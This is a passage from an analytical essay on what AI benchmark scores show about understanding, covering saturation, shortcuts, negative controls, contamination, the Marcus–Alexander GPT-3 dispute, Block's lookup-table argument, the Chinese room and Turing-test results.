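ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, show how quickly a benchmark can pass from too hard to too easy. The table combines results from ARC Prize's newsletters, its report on the 2025 contest, the contest's paper awards and later sources.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Best result so far | 39% | – |
| July 2024 | Best result so far | just over 40% | – |
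| 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | about 45% | about 8% |
| End of 2025 contest | Best contest entry | – | 24% |
| End of 2025 contest | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 85.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 92.5% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Contest entries had to run cheaply, and the winner cost about $0.20 a puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20. The June 2026 score comes from LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*, which had no verified results for this benchmark. ARC Prize verified the July score, and the August score comes from Agarwal and Jain's survey of published results.

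Even so, scores on ARC-AGI-2 have clearly risen. The best verified score for a commercial model was 37.6 per cent at the end of the 2025 contest, and about eight months later GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 92.5 per cent. If all the puzzles were equally hard, each would give about 30 per cent as much information about the later model as about the earlier one. On the same assumption, each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives about a tenth of the maximum possible information about a model that scores 97.5 per cent.

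*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, 2026) previewed a replacement test, ARC-AGI-3, in January, when the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still far from perfect. Cost can also separate systems with similar scores, so even a nearly saturated benchmark can show that one model solves the same puzzles more cheaply.

### Failing to separate explanations before saturation

The Tiny Recursive Model is a network with about 7 million parameters, at most a thousandth as many as a typical leading language model. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, above the July 2024 record. ARC-AGI-1 was then a good test for comparing systems, because scores were far from both the minimum and the maximum. But a score in the forties was poor evidence of broad reasoning ability, because a small network built for such puzzles could also achieve it.

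Another entry in the 2025 contest, CompressARC, is harder to interpret. It had no earlier training and worked on each puzzle separately, looking for a short description of it. It solved between 20 and 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Queloz and Beckmann link understanding to compression that also supports prediction, so they might credit it with a little understanding of the puzzles it solved, but hardly anyone would credit it with understanding anything else. So whether its score counts as a false pass depends on what the test is meant to show.

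A test can have this weakness from the start. The contract-law test, in which the false statements contained "always" and "never", could not give a likelihood ratio above 3.33, whatever the models scored. If some models had learned this cue and others hadn't, the scores would be widely spread and the saturation index would be low, so an evaluator who looked only at the spread would think the test was highly informative.

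Item response theory doesn't solve this, because *θ* is whatever ability best accounts for the pattern of answers, which may be knowledge of contract law or skill at spotting the cue. Suppose that none of 100 models understands contract law, but 30 have learned the cue. Those 30 get all ten ordinary statements right, while the other 70 guess and get about five right. If the evaluator then adds the true statement containing "always", about 3 of the 30 cue-users get it right, compared with about 35 of the 70 guessers.

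So the models with the highest scores do worst on the new item. Its *a* in the formula would be negative. Exam designers usually treat such an item as faulty and remove it, but here they would be removing the only item that could expose the shortcut. Selecting items only for how well they discriminate between models can therefore make a test worse at distinguishing between explanations for the models' scores.

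FrontierMath has some protection against this because its answers are hard to guess and its reviewers look for shortcuts. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions, so memorisation could also explain its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems that OpenAI could see with its results on problems that Epoch had held back. On Tier 4, the model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the others, the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so exposure may have had a small effect, though a large one on Tier 4 looks unlikely.

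### Still separating explanations after saturation

Learner drivers in Britain have to read a number plate from 20 metres away before their driving test. Nearly all of them can, so the check is useless for ranking them. A pass is still good evidence of adequate sight, because someone with very poor sight would probably fail. If 99 per cent of people with adequate sight pass and 2 per cent of people without it do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 50, regardless of how many learners have adequate sight.

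In the same way, a benchmark that every current model passes may be a valid test of something they have all mastered. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't bad in itself, and that saturating a valid benchmark means the task is solved. Their index can't confirm that a benchmark is valid, since it uses only the number of items and the scores. A thousand questions on basic arithmetic would produce the same index whether the models had all learned to add or had all memorised the answers.

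Agarwal and Jain write that a strong score on a saturated benchmark demonstrates competence, though not that a model is among the best. They are right about the limit, but a strong score demonstrates competence only if memory is unlikely to explain it. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known issue with MATH-500, for example. Models may well be competent at the level of mathematics it tests, as their results on newer tests suggest, but their MATH-500 scores add little evidence of this.

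A test can still distinguish well between explanations of a model's successes when scores are near zero. GPT-6 Astra's 3 per cent on FrontierMath Erdős is too low to support a fine ranking, but the problems were open when Bloom chose them, and a program checks every proof. Each success is therefore strong evidence against plain recall, unless a proof had gone unnoticed in the literature. A success doesn't settle which account of understanding the model satisfies.

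The table gives an example of each combination.

| Separates models? | Separates explanations? | Example | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | FrontierMath in June 2026, at least against guessing | A ranking, and some evidence that the better models solved the problems mathematically |
| Yes | No | The contract-law statements, when only some models have learned the cue | A ranking that may reflect skill with the cue and not knowledge of law |
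| No | Yes | A valid test that every model passes, or FrontierMath Erdős near its floor | Evidence about how a model succeeded, but no fine ranking |
| No | No | MATH-500 for the leading models, unless memory can be ruled out | Neither a ranking nor much evidence of understanding |

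## What would justify an update on a test that nearly every system passes?

When nearly every system passes a test, another pass is expected and should change an evaluator's mind very little. Suppose that 95 per cent of the systems that understand contract law pass a test, and so do 90 per cent of those that don't. A pass multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.10, which halves them. An evaluator who starts at 20 per cent would move to 21 per cent after a pass and 11 per cent after a failure. About 13 passes on independent tests of this kind would offset one failure.

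This asymmetry follows from the rules of probability. Before the test, the average of the evaluator's possible conclusions, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her present opinion. Otherwise she should change her mind before seeing the result. She expects a pass with a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.91, and

0.91 × 20.9% + 0.09 × 11.1% ≈ 20%.

The common result can move her only a little, and the rare one has to move her further to balance it. (A failure caused by a badly formatted reply would still mean little.)

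Suppose 95 per cent of systems that understand pass a test, and so do 90 per cent of systems that don't. Raising the first rate to 100 per cent would increase the ratio between them only to 1.11, but cutting the second to 10 per cent would increase it to 9.5, making a pass much stronger evidence of understanding. A proposal for getting stronger evidence from such a test must therefore either make a pass less likely without understanding or show that it was already less likely than assumed. Neither a high pass rate nor a saturation index can show this.

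### Systems that ought to fail

The most direct approach is to run negative controls, systems known to lack the ability, and count how many pass. On a multiple-choice test, one simple control is a model given the answer options without the questions. With four options it should score about 25 per cent, and on 100 items it would almost never score above 40 by luck. If it scores 60, the options contain clues to the right answers. On the contract-law test, where the right option was nearly always the longest, a control that had learned this cue would pass without the questions.

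A high score on this control shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the questions may not use it. A strong model might also infer the question from the four options, which takes some knowledge of law.

Low scores from controls are reassuring only if there are enough controls. If none of *n* independent controls passes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of a pass without understanding is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For five controls that limit is 45 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for a pass could be as low as 2.1. For twenty it is 14 per cent, and the ratio is at least 6.8. Controls trained on similar data provide less evidence because they tend to learn the same shortcuts. A more capable system may also find a shortcut too subtle for any of the controls to find.

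Simple programs make good controls because nobody disputes what they lack. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, describe an example from robotics. Researchers compared controllers that had learned to move simulated robots with a minimal program that produces a fixed rhythm and never reads the robot's sensors. The fixed rhythm was competitive on the usual benchmarks, so a good score there was no evidence that a learned controller was using its sensor data sensibly. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the fixed rhythm was unaffected.

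*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) compares Centaur, the language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, with five general-purpose language models. In the task, a player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other one. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure, and the chances of treasure drift during the game. The five general-purpose models served as controls. They had no training on these experiments but could look up information about the task's rewards.

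The measure was the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a system gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better. The last column of the table converts each average back into a typical probability.

| System | Average −log *p* | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Best control (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.54 | 58% |
| Worst control (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.58 | 56% |
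| Cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, on which Centaur is based | 0.63 | 53% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that systems with no claim to humanlike mechanisms can come close to Centaur's results, so the results don't show that Centaur has such mechanisms. Four of the five controls were still significantly worse than Centaur on an approximate test. The comparison is also rough because the study estimated the controls' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Centaur's come directly from the model.

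A further check weakens the demonstration. When the researchers removed information about the current trial's reward from the material that the controls could look up, the performance of the two models they tested dropped almost to that of a coin toss, with scores of 0.67 and 0.69. Players find out whether they have won treasure only after making both choices, so if the original material included that outcome, the controls had a clue that the players did not.

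A deeper problem is the choice of controls, which Da Pelo and colleagues call non-cognitive. The controls are large language models, and whether such models have cognitive abilities is part of the dispute. Someone who thinks that GPT-5.1 reasons about the rockets can accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion. The same problem arose with false-belief stories, where one side used as negative controls the systems that the other side considered successes. The rocket experiment does show that a model can get fairly close to Centaur without training on ten million human decisions.

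### Items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

Once a control has revealed a shortcut, the tester can write items on which the shortcut and the concept lead to different answers. The statement that was true despite containing "always" was one such item. Suppose a model that relies on the cue gets such an item right 10 per cent of the time, and a model that understands the concept gets it right 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5 for a right answer and 1/18 for a wrong one. A right answer would raise the evaluator's initial estimate of 20 per cent to 70 per cent, and a wrong one would lower it to about 1 per cent.

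A dispute over GPT-3, a much older model, illustrates the method. Because GPT-3 did well on false-belief stories, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind had emerged in it by itself. In Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Kosinski had taken his stories from famous experiments. Scientific articles had cited the two original papers more than 11,000 times, and at least seven Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments, so GPT-3 could have matched the stories to text in its training data.

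Marcus and Davis pointed to a variation in which Mark moves Anne's bookmark while she is away. ChatGPT's answer missed that Anne would expect the bookmark to be where she had left it. It also had her start reading from page 60, as if moving the bookmark had changed how far she had read. The example fits their explanation, but a failure rate can't be estimated from one story. The drop in GPT-5.2's scores when symbols replaced the digits in its puzzles is firmer evidence of the same type.

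A new version may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The bookmark story requires the reader to know what bookmarks are for as well as what Anne believes. A tester can check for this with a second variation that changes the story just as much but leaves the shortcut's answer correct. If the model fails both versions, the shortcut doesn't explain the failures.

Marcus and Davis also recommend repeating a test in another language the model knows. A model that can translate a problem into German but solve it only in English is probably relying on the English wording. Still, a variation rules out only the shortcuts it disrupts, and it becomes less useful once developers have trained on it.

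### Evidence about how the system got there

Cherep, Singh and Maes describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats. The discount isn't enough to tell them apart, but a record of the conversation would be. For a model, the record may be its stated rule, its working or its sequence of actions. Such a record adds to the evidence of understanding if a system without understanding would rarely produce it. On ConceptARC, for instance, asking for the rule showed that some correct answers came from unintended rules.

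In mathematics, a proof justifies an update better than a numerical answer does. For the *First Proof* challenge, mathematicians supplied ten questions from their own research. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident proofs for all ten problems in the first batch, in February 2026, but only two held up when experts read them.

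But expert judgement is slow, and experts disagree. OpenAI entered the challenge with a newer model and at first thought at least five of its proofs were probably right. By the time it raised the number to six, other mathematicians had found possible gaps in at least one of them.

Evidence about how a system produces its answers adds nothing if it was bound to match those answers. People take longer over choices they are uncertain about, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in people's response times. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this is not separate evidence that Centaur works as people do, because its uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that developers trained to match people's choices. Any model that predicts the choices well should therefore predict the times well too, whatever its mechanism. Llama 3.1, without Centaur's training,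 accounted for 75 per cent of the variation.

### Success on tasks of another kind

A person who understands a subject can usually do things with it that they haven't practised. So an evaluator can test for another ability that the system should have if it understands, but that the rival explanation wouldn't predict.

AI systems had reached gold-medal scores in mathematics contests by 2025. They may have done this by learning a large stock of contest techniques, so research problems were a natural next test. The organisers of *First Proof*, one such test, each contributed a question that had come up in their own unpublished work (*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, The Indian Express, 2026). *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch, released in June.

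The February models solved two research problems out of ten. If contest techniques alone give a 20 per cent success rate, the chance of solving six or more out of ten is about 1 in 160. Contest techniques would then be a poor explanation of the June result, provided the two batches were equally hard, which nobody has established. The 20 per cent figure is also very rough, because with only ten problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent.

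A second project, *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows that failure on a new kind of task is harder to interpret. It tested eleven models from 2025 and early 2026 on new problems commissioned from mathematicians. GPT-5 scored 72 per cent on a set that ranged from school contests to early graduate work, but 26 per cent on a harder set at graduate and research level. The best model with public weights, Kimi 2.5, fell from 66 to 14 per cent.

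Son and colleagues suggest that models with public weights carry their skills over to unpublished mathematics less reliably. But they included many of the hard problems only after several large models with public weights had failed to solve them, including two of the models they later tested. This filter lowered those two models' scores, but it can't fully explain the result, since Kimi 2.5 wasn't part of the filter and still did poorly.

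Five teams of people also had four and a half hours to attempt 79 of the problems. The team of researchers with PhDs scored lower than the best undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for contests. Son and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the range of topics rather than a difference in ability. That is reasonable, and the same caution applies to models. If published mathematicians can do badly on a mathematics test, a low score isn't strong evidence that the test-taker doesn't understand mathematics.

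### Old material with a new demand

SOOHAK also contains 99 flawed problems, which the organisers had rejected as submissions because they contained a contradiction, left out an assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the problem as flawed. It gets none for giving an answer, or for declining to answer without engaging with the mathematics. A system that has learned to produce a number for anything resembling a contest question will fail, so a system is less likely to succeed without some grasp of what the problem says.

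Each model made three attempts at each problem. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded, then the share of flawed problems that a model identified at least once.

| Model | Easier problems solved | Hard problems solved | Flaws identified | Identified at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 63.1% | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
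| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7% | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.2% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

No model averaged as much as 50 per cent at spotting flawed problems, although six of the eleven spotted more than half of them at least once. The models rank quite differently on this task than on solving problems. When GPT-OSS-120B could reason for longer, the share of hard problems it solved at least once rose from 18.5 to 29.7 per cent, but the share of flawed problems it spotted at least once fell from 60.6 to 55.6 per cent. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* says that more computation makes models better at solving problems but not at admitting that one has no answer.

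The study doesn't report how often models called a sound problem flawed, which matters because a model that objected to everything could do very well. However, GLM-5 solved 63.1 per cent of the easier problems, so it can't have rejected more than 36.9 per cent of them, and it identified 49.5 per cent of the flawed ones. If the flawed problems were otherwise like the easier set, GLM-5 was at least 1.3 times as likely to object to a flawed problem as to a sound one. The true ratio may be much higher, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

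The models may have failed to report the flaws out of habit rather than a lack of understanding. Exam candidates learn to assume that a question has an answer, and someone who notices a missing assumption may supply it without saying so. Models may have acquired the same habit, because developers train them on a great many problems that all have answers. A tester could check this by telling the models beforehand that some problems are faulty. A large improvement, without many false alarms on sound problems, would point to habit. It would also help to know how many mathematicians notice the flaws, but the human teams received none of these problems.

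No one appears to have published SOOHAK scores for the leading models of late 2026. The organisers plan to release the problems late in the year. Until then, they test models on request.

### When a later finding changes an old verdict

Evaluators sometimes discover a shortcut in a test years after a system has passed it. They then have to replace the old likelihood ratio with the one they would have used had they known about the shortcut. The table shows this calculation for the multiple-choice test of contract law, starting from a prior of 20 per cent.

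| What the evaluator knows | Chance of a pass without understanding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed | 0.05 | 19 | 83% |
| The right option was nearly always the longest | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| This model didn't rely on length | 0.20 | 4.75 | 54% |

The discovery takes the evaluator almost back to where she started, but not below 20 per cent, because it only removes a reason for thinking that the model understands. A headline saying that a model "never understood" contract law would overstate the finding.

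To reach the last row, she could lengthen the wrong options and run the test again. A model that relied on length would change many of its answers. If this one gives the same answers as before, its old pass regains some of its value, but not all of it, since a test writer who overlooked one cue may have overlooked others. She therefore now puts the chance of a pass without understanding at 0.20 instead of 0.05. The retest also restores value only to this model's pass, whereas the discovery of the cue reduced the value of every model's pass.

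Memorisation is harder to rule out in this way. Marcus and Davis suggest retraining GPT-3 on text with every mention of the false-belief experiments removed. If it still passed, the original result would be much more impressive. They didn't expect anyone to do this, and the cost of retraining a model of that size would be enough to discourage most people. Evaluators usually have to settle for indirect evidence, such as similar scores on problems the developer had never seen.

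### Six failures of GPT-3

Critics who discount a pass and propose a harder test are often accused of moving the goalposts. Marcus and Davis had this argument with the blogger Scott Alexander. Their August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review gave six examples of what they called GPT-3's lack of comprehension. In one, a person pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half.

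In June 2022, Alexander's *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, described how a newer version of GPT-3 responded to the same six prompts. This time the drinker took a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste, and the table's owner removed its legs. Alexander counted four clear successes, one failure and one half-success, in which a lawyer still wore a bathing suit to court but realised that it was inappropriate. He also tried similar prompts of his own to check whether OpenAI had added the published ones by hand, and concluded that it hadn't.

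Alexander saw a pattern in which critics listed tasks that they said required real intelligence, a larger model of the same kind did them a year or two later, and the critics then found new tasks. He predicted that a larger but otherwise similar program would fix the mistakes of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He made a three-year bet on this with a reader called Vitor, who thought DALL-E made those mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world.

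Marcus and Davis replied that six examples were too few to measure progress, and that Alexander had retested only failures. Such a test can detect improvement but not deterioration. In 2020, GPT-3 had got 45 per cent of their longer original list right, 45 per cent wrong and 10 per cent borderline. They reran the whole list in June 2022 and found 50 per cent right, 40 per cent wrong and 10 per cent borderline. A few answers that had been right were now wrong. In 2020, for example, the model correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five.

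Marcus and Davis's objection to the selection is sound. If a model got any question right 45 per cent of the time, at random, and someone picked six of its failures and asked it those questions again, it would get at least four right about a quarter of the time without having improved. But Marcus and Davis also noticed that the newer model was much less likely to say something completely absurd, which is real progress that a count of right and wrong answers leaves out.

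Alexander and Marcus were also predicting different things. Alexander expected particular mistakes to disappear. Marcus accepted that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely (quoted in SSC Podcast, 2022), but he expected new mistakes of the same kind to be easy to find. He offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*). Alexander declined because he agreed that they would.

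Neither prediction settles whether GPT-3 understood anything. Alexander made the same point about his own results, using the example of ELIZA, the early chatbot. Someone might complain that ELIZA responds to "Hello" an hour into a conversation as if you had just arrived. A new version could fix this and still have nothing like human intelligence.

### Correcting a flaw or raising the standard

A critic can coherently treat GPT-3's failures as revealing and its later successes as unimportant because of the asymmetry described at the start of this section. On a very easy question, 99.9 per cent of systems that understand might give the right answer, along with 94 per cent of those that don't. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, and a wrong one has a ratio of 1/60. Marcus and Davis take roughly this view when they write that a wrong answer to a simple question shows definite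 gaps in understanding.

A critic who said beforehand that no mere pattern-matcher could do the task can't use this defence. That claim implies that the chance of a pass without understanding is near zero, which makes a pass strong evidence of understanding. After a pass, the critic can either accept that evidence or withdraw the claim. Withdrawing it is legitimate if there is a reason, such as a negative control also passing. Saying that there must be a shortcut somewhere isn't enough, because a critic could say that after every pass, just as a defender could blame every failure on the test.

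A harder test corrects a flaw if it lowers the chance of passing without understanding and people who understand are still about as likely to pass. If many of them now fail, it has raised the standard. Testers can check which has happened by giving the new version to people who everyone agrees understand the subject. Readers who can work out why a sports car passed a mail truck will have little trouble with a new sentence in which the mail truck passes the sports car, so that change corrects a flaw. Most people who understand school mathematics would fail SOOHAK's research-level problems, so those problems raise the standard. It's unclear which of the two SOOHAK's flawed problems do, because nobody has published a human score for them.

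Researchers often have good reasons to raise the standard, such as comparing stronger models. But the old result still supports the same claim. For example, a model's failure at research mathematics doesn't change whether it understands school mathematics.

### Writing the criterion down first

Both sides could avoid much of this argument by saying in advance what each result would mean. They would need to state the claim, the method for choosing items, the controls, the pass mark and who will judge. They should also estimate how often systems with and without understanding would pass. A critic who writes down 95 per cent for systems with understanding and 10 per cent for systems without it has agreed to multiply the odds of understanding by about 9.5 after a pass. If he later raises the second figure to 90 per cent, everyone can see the change and ask why.

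Marcus's proposed bet shows why the pass mark should be a rate. Suppose he and Davis tried 500 prompts in a day on a model that was wrong 1 per cent of the time. They would expect to find five failures, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 per cent. On a model that was wrong 40 per cent of the time, they would expect 200. Unless the bettors agree on how many failures count as "lots", and out of how many attempts, finding some in a day is little evidence of which kind of model they have.

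People who search for successes can make the opposite mistake and overestimate a system. The Decoder reports that language models have produced some striking proofs, including one for a problem posed by Paul Erdős. But when the mathematician Terence Tao systematically checked Erdős's open problems, the models had succeeded on only 1 or 2 per cent, mostly the easier ones.

Agreeing on the criteria in advance stops people from choosing the topic, the pass mark or the interpretation to suit the result. *First Proof* encrypted its solutions before the contest and required that all the mathematical ideas come from the AI. Even so, OpenAI's mathematicians worked alongside its models, and people questioned whether the rules allowed that. Agreeing in advance also doesn't improve a poor test. If a model without understanding has a 90 per cent chance of passing, it will have the same chance after everyone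 has agreed on the criteria.

Alexander's bet also needed clearer criteria for winning. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* lists his post "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" and a later one, "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

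## Can behaviour alone settle the question, and what does inspecting the mechanism add?

Even if both sides agree in advance on the items and the pass mark, a behavioural test shows only a system's outputs. A tester could expose LOOK-UP, the program with a table of falling times, by asking about a time missing from the table. No question would expose a table without gaps, and philosophers have used such a table to argue that behaviour alone can never establish understanding.

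### A table with every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason, but the argument works equally well for understanding.

He stated the opposing view generously. "Whatever anyone types" means that a system can't succeed just because the judge asked easy questions. "Capacity" means that an intelligent person who is paralysed, or pretending to be stupid, still counts. He also granted that someone could define "sensible" without already assuming intelligence, although he doubted it. His argument then runs as follows:

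1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A very large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, they could write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three, and so on.
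4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so the opposing view must call it intelligent.
5. But the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it prints.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

A committed behaviourist could reject the fifth step and call the machine intelligent. Block replies with a story about Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Once we know how he does it, we stop thinking of him as a genius, although his moves are the same.

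Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without working the way people do. If Martians wrote for our journals and we enjoyed their films, he says, it would be crude to call them unintelligent just because their brains processed information differently. His argument excludes only systems whose processing is as simple as the table's, so it avoids what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

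### The size of the table

The table would be enormous. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, strings of 1,000 characters (roughly 200 words). Most are gibberish. A common estimate is that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, which would make the number of plausible strings closer to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Block considered a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation and noted that this is more than the number of particles in the universe.

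He didn't think this mattered. The view he was attacking is about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. If someone defined a triangle as a shape with three equal sides, a conceivable triangle with unequal sides would refute the definition, even if nobody could draw it.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber thinks the physical limit on the size of a lookup table matters a great deal to anyone who uses the Turing test as evidence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) estimated that the universe can store at most about 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that size could cover every possible conversation only up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say and about three and a half minutes to type at 40 words a minute.

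In a later calculation, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also considered where the machine would keep its table. A judge who supplies *β* bits of information a second for *t* seconds can produce about 2^(*βt*) different conversations, and the machine needs at least one stored bit for each. With *N* bits of storage, the longest test it can be sure of passing is therefore

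*t* = log₂(*N*)/*β*.

At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, *β* is about 16.7. The size of the store makes little difference, because doubling *N* adds only 0.06 seconds.

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring how long signals take to cross it | 36.6 seconds |
| 13.5 light-seconds in radius, so that a signal can get there and back during the test | 26.9 seconds |
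| The size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The first four rows assume that a bit fits into the smallest volume physics allows, which greatly overestimates realistic storage capacity. Only the last row uses a density that might be practical, and its result is consistent with the claim in Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting a few seconds at most.

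The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. A lookup table that size could cover everything a judge might say only up to about eight words. If such a model converses sensibly for an hour on any topic, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

### What the reply concedes

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, because the table is conceivable and so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He also accepts that a system must not have memorised its replies, which is a condition on its internal workings. But he argues that a tester can check this condition from outside, provided the machine is no bigger than the universe. Block had already said that anyone who added such a condition had conceded his main point, that internal processing matters.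 Both can be right, since Block's argument is about what "intelligence" means and Shieber's is about evidence for it.

Shieber's argument also depends on the questions being unpredictable. A table of answers to everything a judge might ask grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but a table for a known list of questions grows only in proportion to the list. The answers to a thousand benchmark questions, at 100 characters each, would fit in about 100 kilobytes. The argument therefore can't rule out memorisation when a benchmark has leaked.

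The physical limit on storage rules out only pure memorisation. It sets no useful limit on the hybrid Block suggested, which combines a modest lookup table with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine wouldn't have to be perfect, since people in long conversations also get bored, misread things and ramble. Shortcuts such as Claude's rule for the middle colour also need very little storage.

Shieber also warns that readers of a published conversation, unlike the judge who picked the questions, don't know whether those questions were unpredictable. The judge may have kept to topics that the programmers had prepared, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo", and the transcript would look just as impressive.

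So a system that relies purely on lookup has practically no chance of passing an unrestricted conversation of reasonable length, and a pass remains strong evidence against that particular explanation.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and receiving questions in Chinese. He uses a rulebook, written in English, to match the symbols and choose which others to pass back out. To people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle argues that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program can't understand it either, because it has nothing the man lacks.

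According to the "systems reply", the man is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system and still not know what any of the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply say this shows only that the man can't report what the system inside him understands.

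No behavioural test can decide between the two sides, because Searle stipulates that the room always passes. In Bayesian terms, he sets the probability that this room passes, given that it doesn't understand, at 1. The dispute is partly about what S refers to in "Does S understand T?", since one side asks about the man and the other about the man with his rulebook.

Inspecting the mechanism wouldn't settle whether Searle's Chinese room understands either, because we already know how the room works and his objection applies to any program. Block's argument is more useful to a tester because it applies to only one kind of program and leaves open whether others could understand.

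In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment in which the system can fail. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts in and impersonates one of them. The octopus copes with small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no useful reply because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

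Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts, and that text contains a great deal of information about those relations. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the prediction that such a system would be stuck, but only weakly, because the web is full of advice about bears and the octopus story itself has been online since 2020. It doesn't refute the claim that meaning requires contact with real bears. Someone who holds that view can say that the chatbot gives good advice without understanding it, but the view then no longer predicts that the chatbot will fail the test.

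### What human judges measure

These thought experiments assume a judge who can reliably tell sensible replies from empty ones. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party Turing test with real judges. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Some models received a prompt to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

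| System | Games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick it as the human about 50 per cent of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people.

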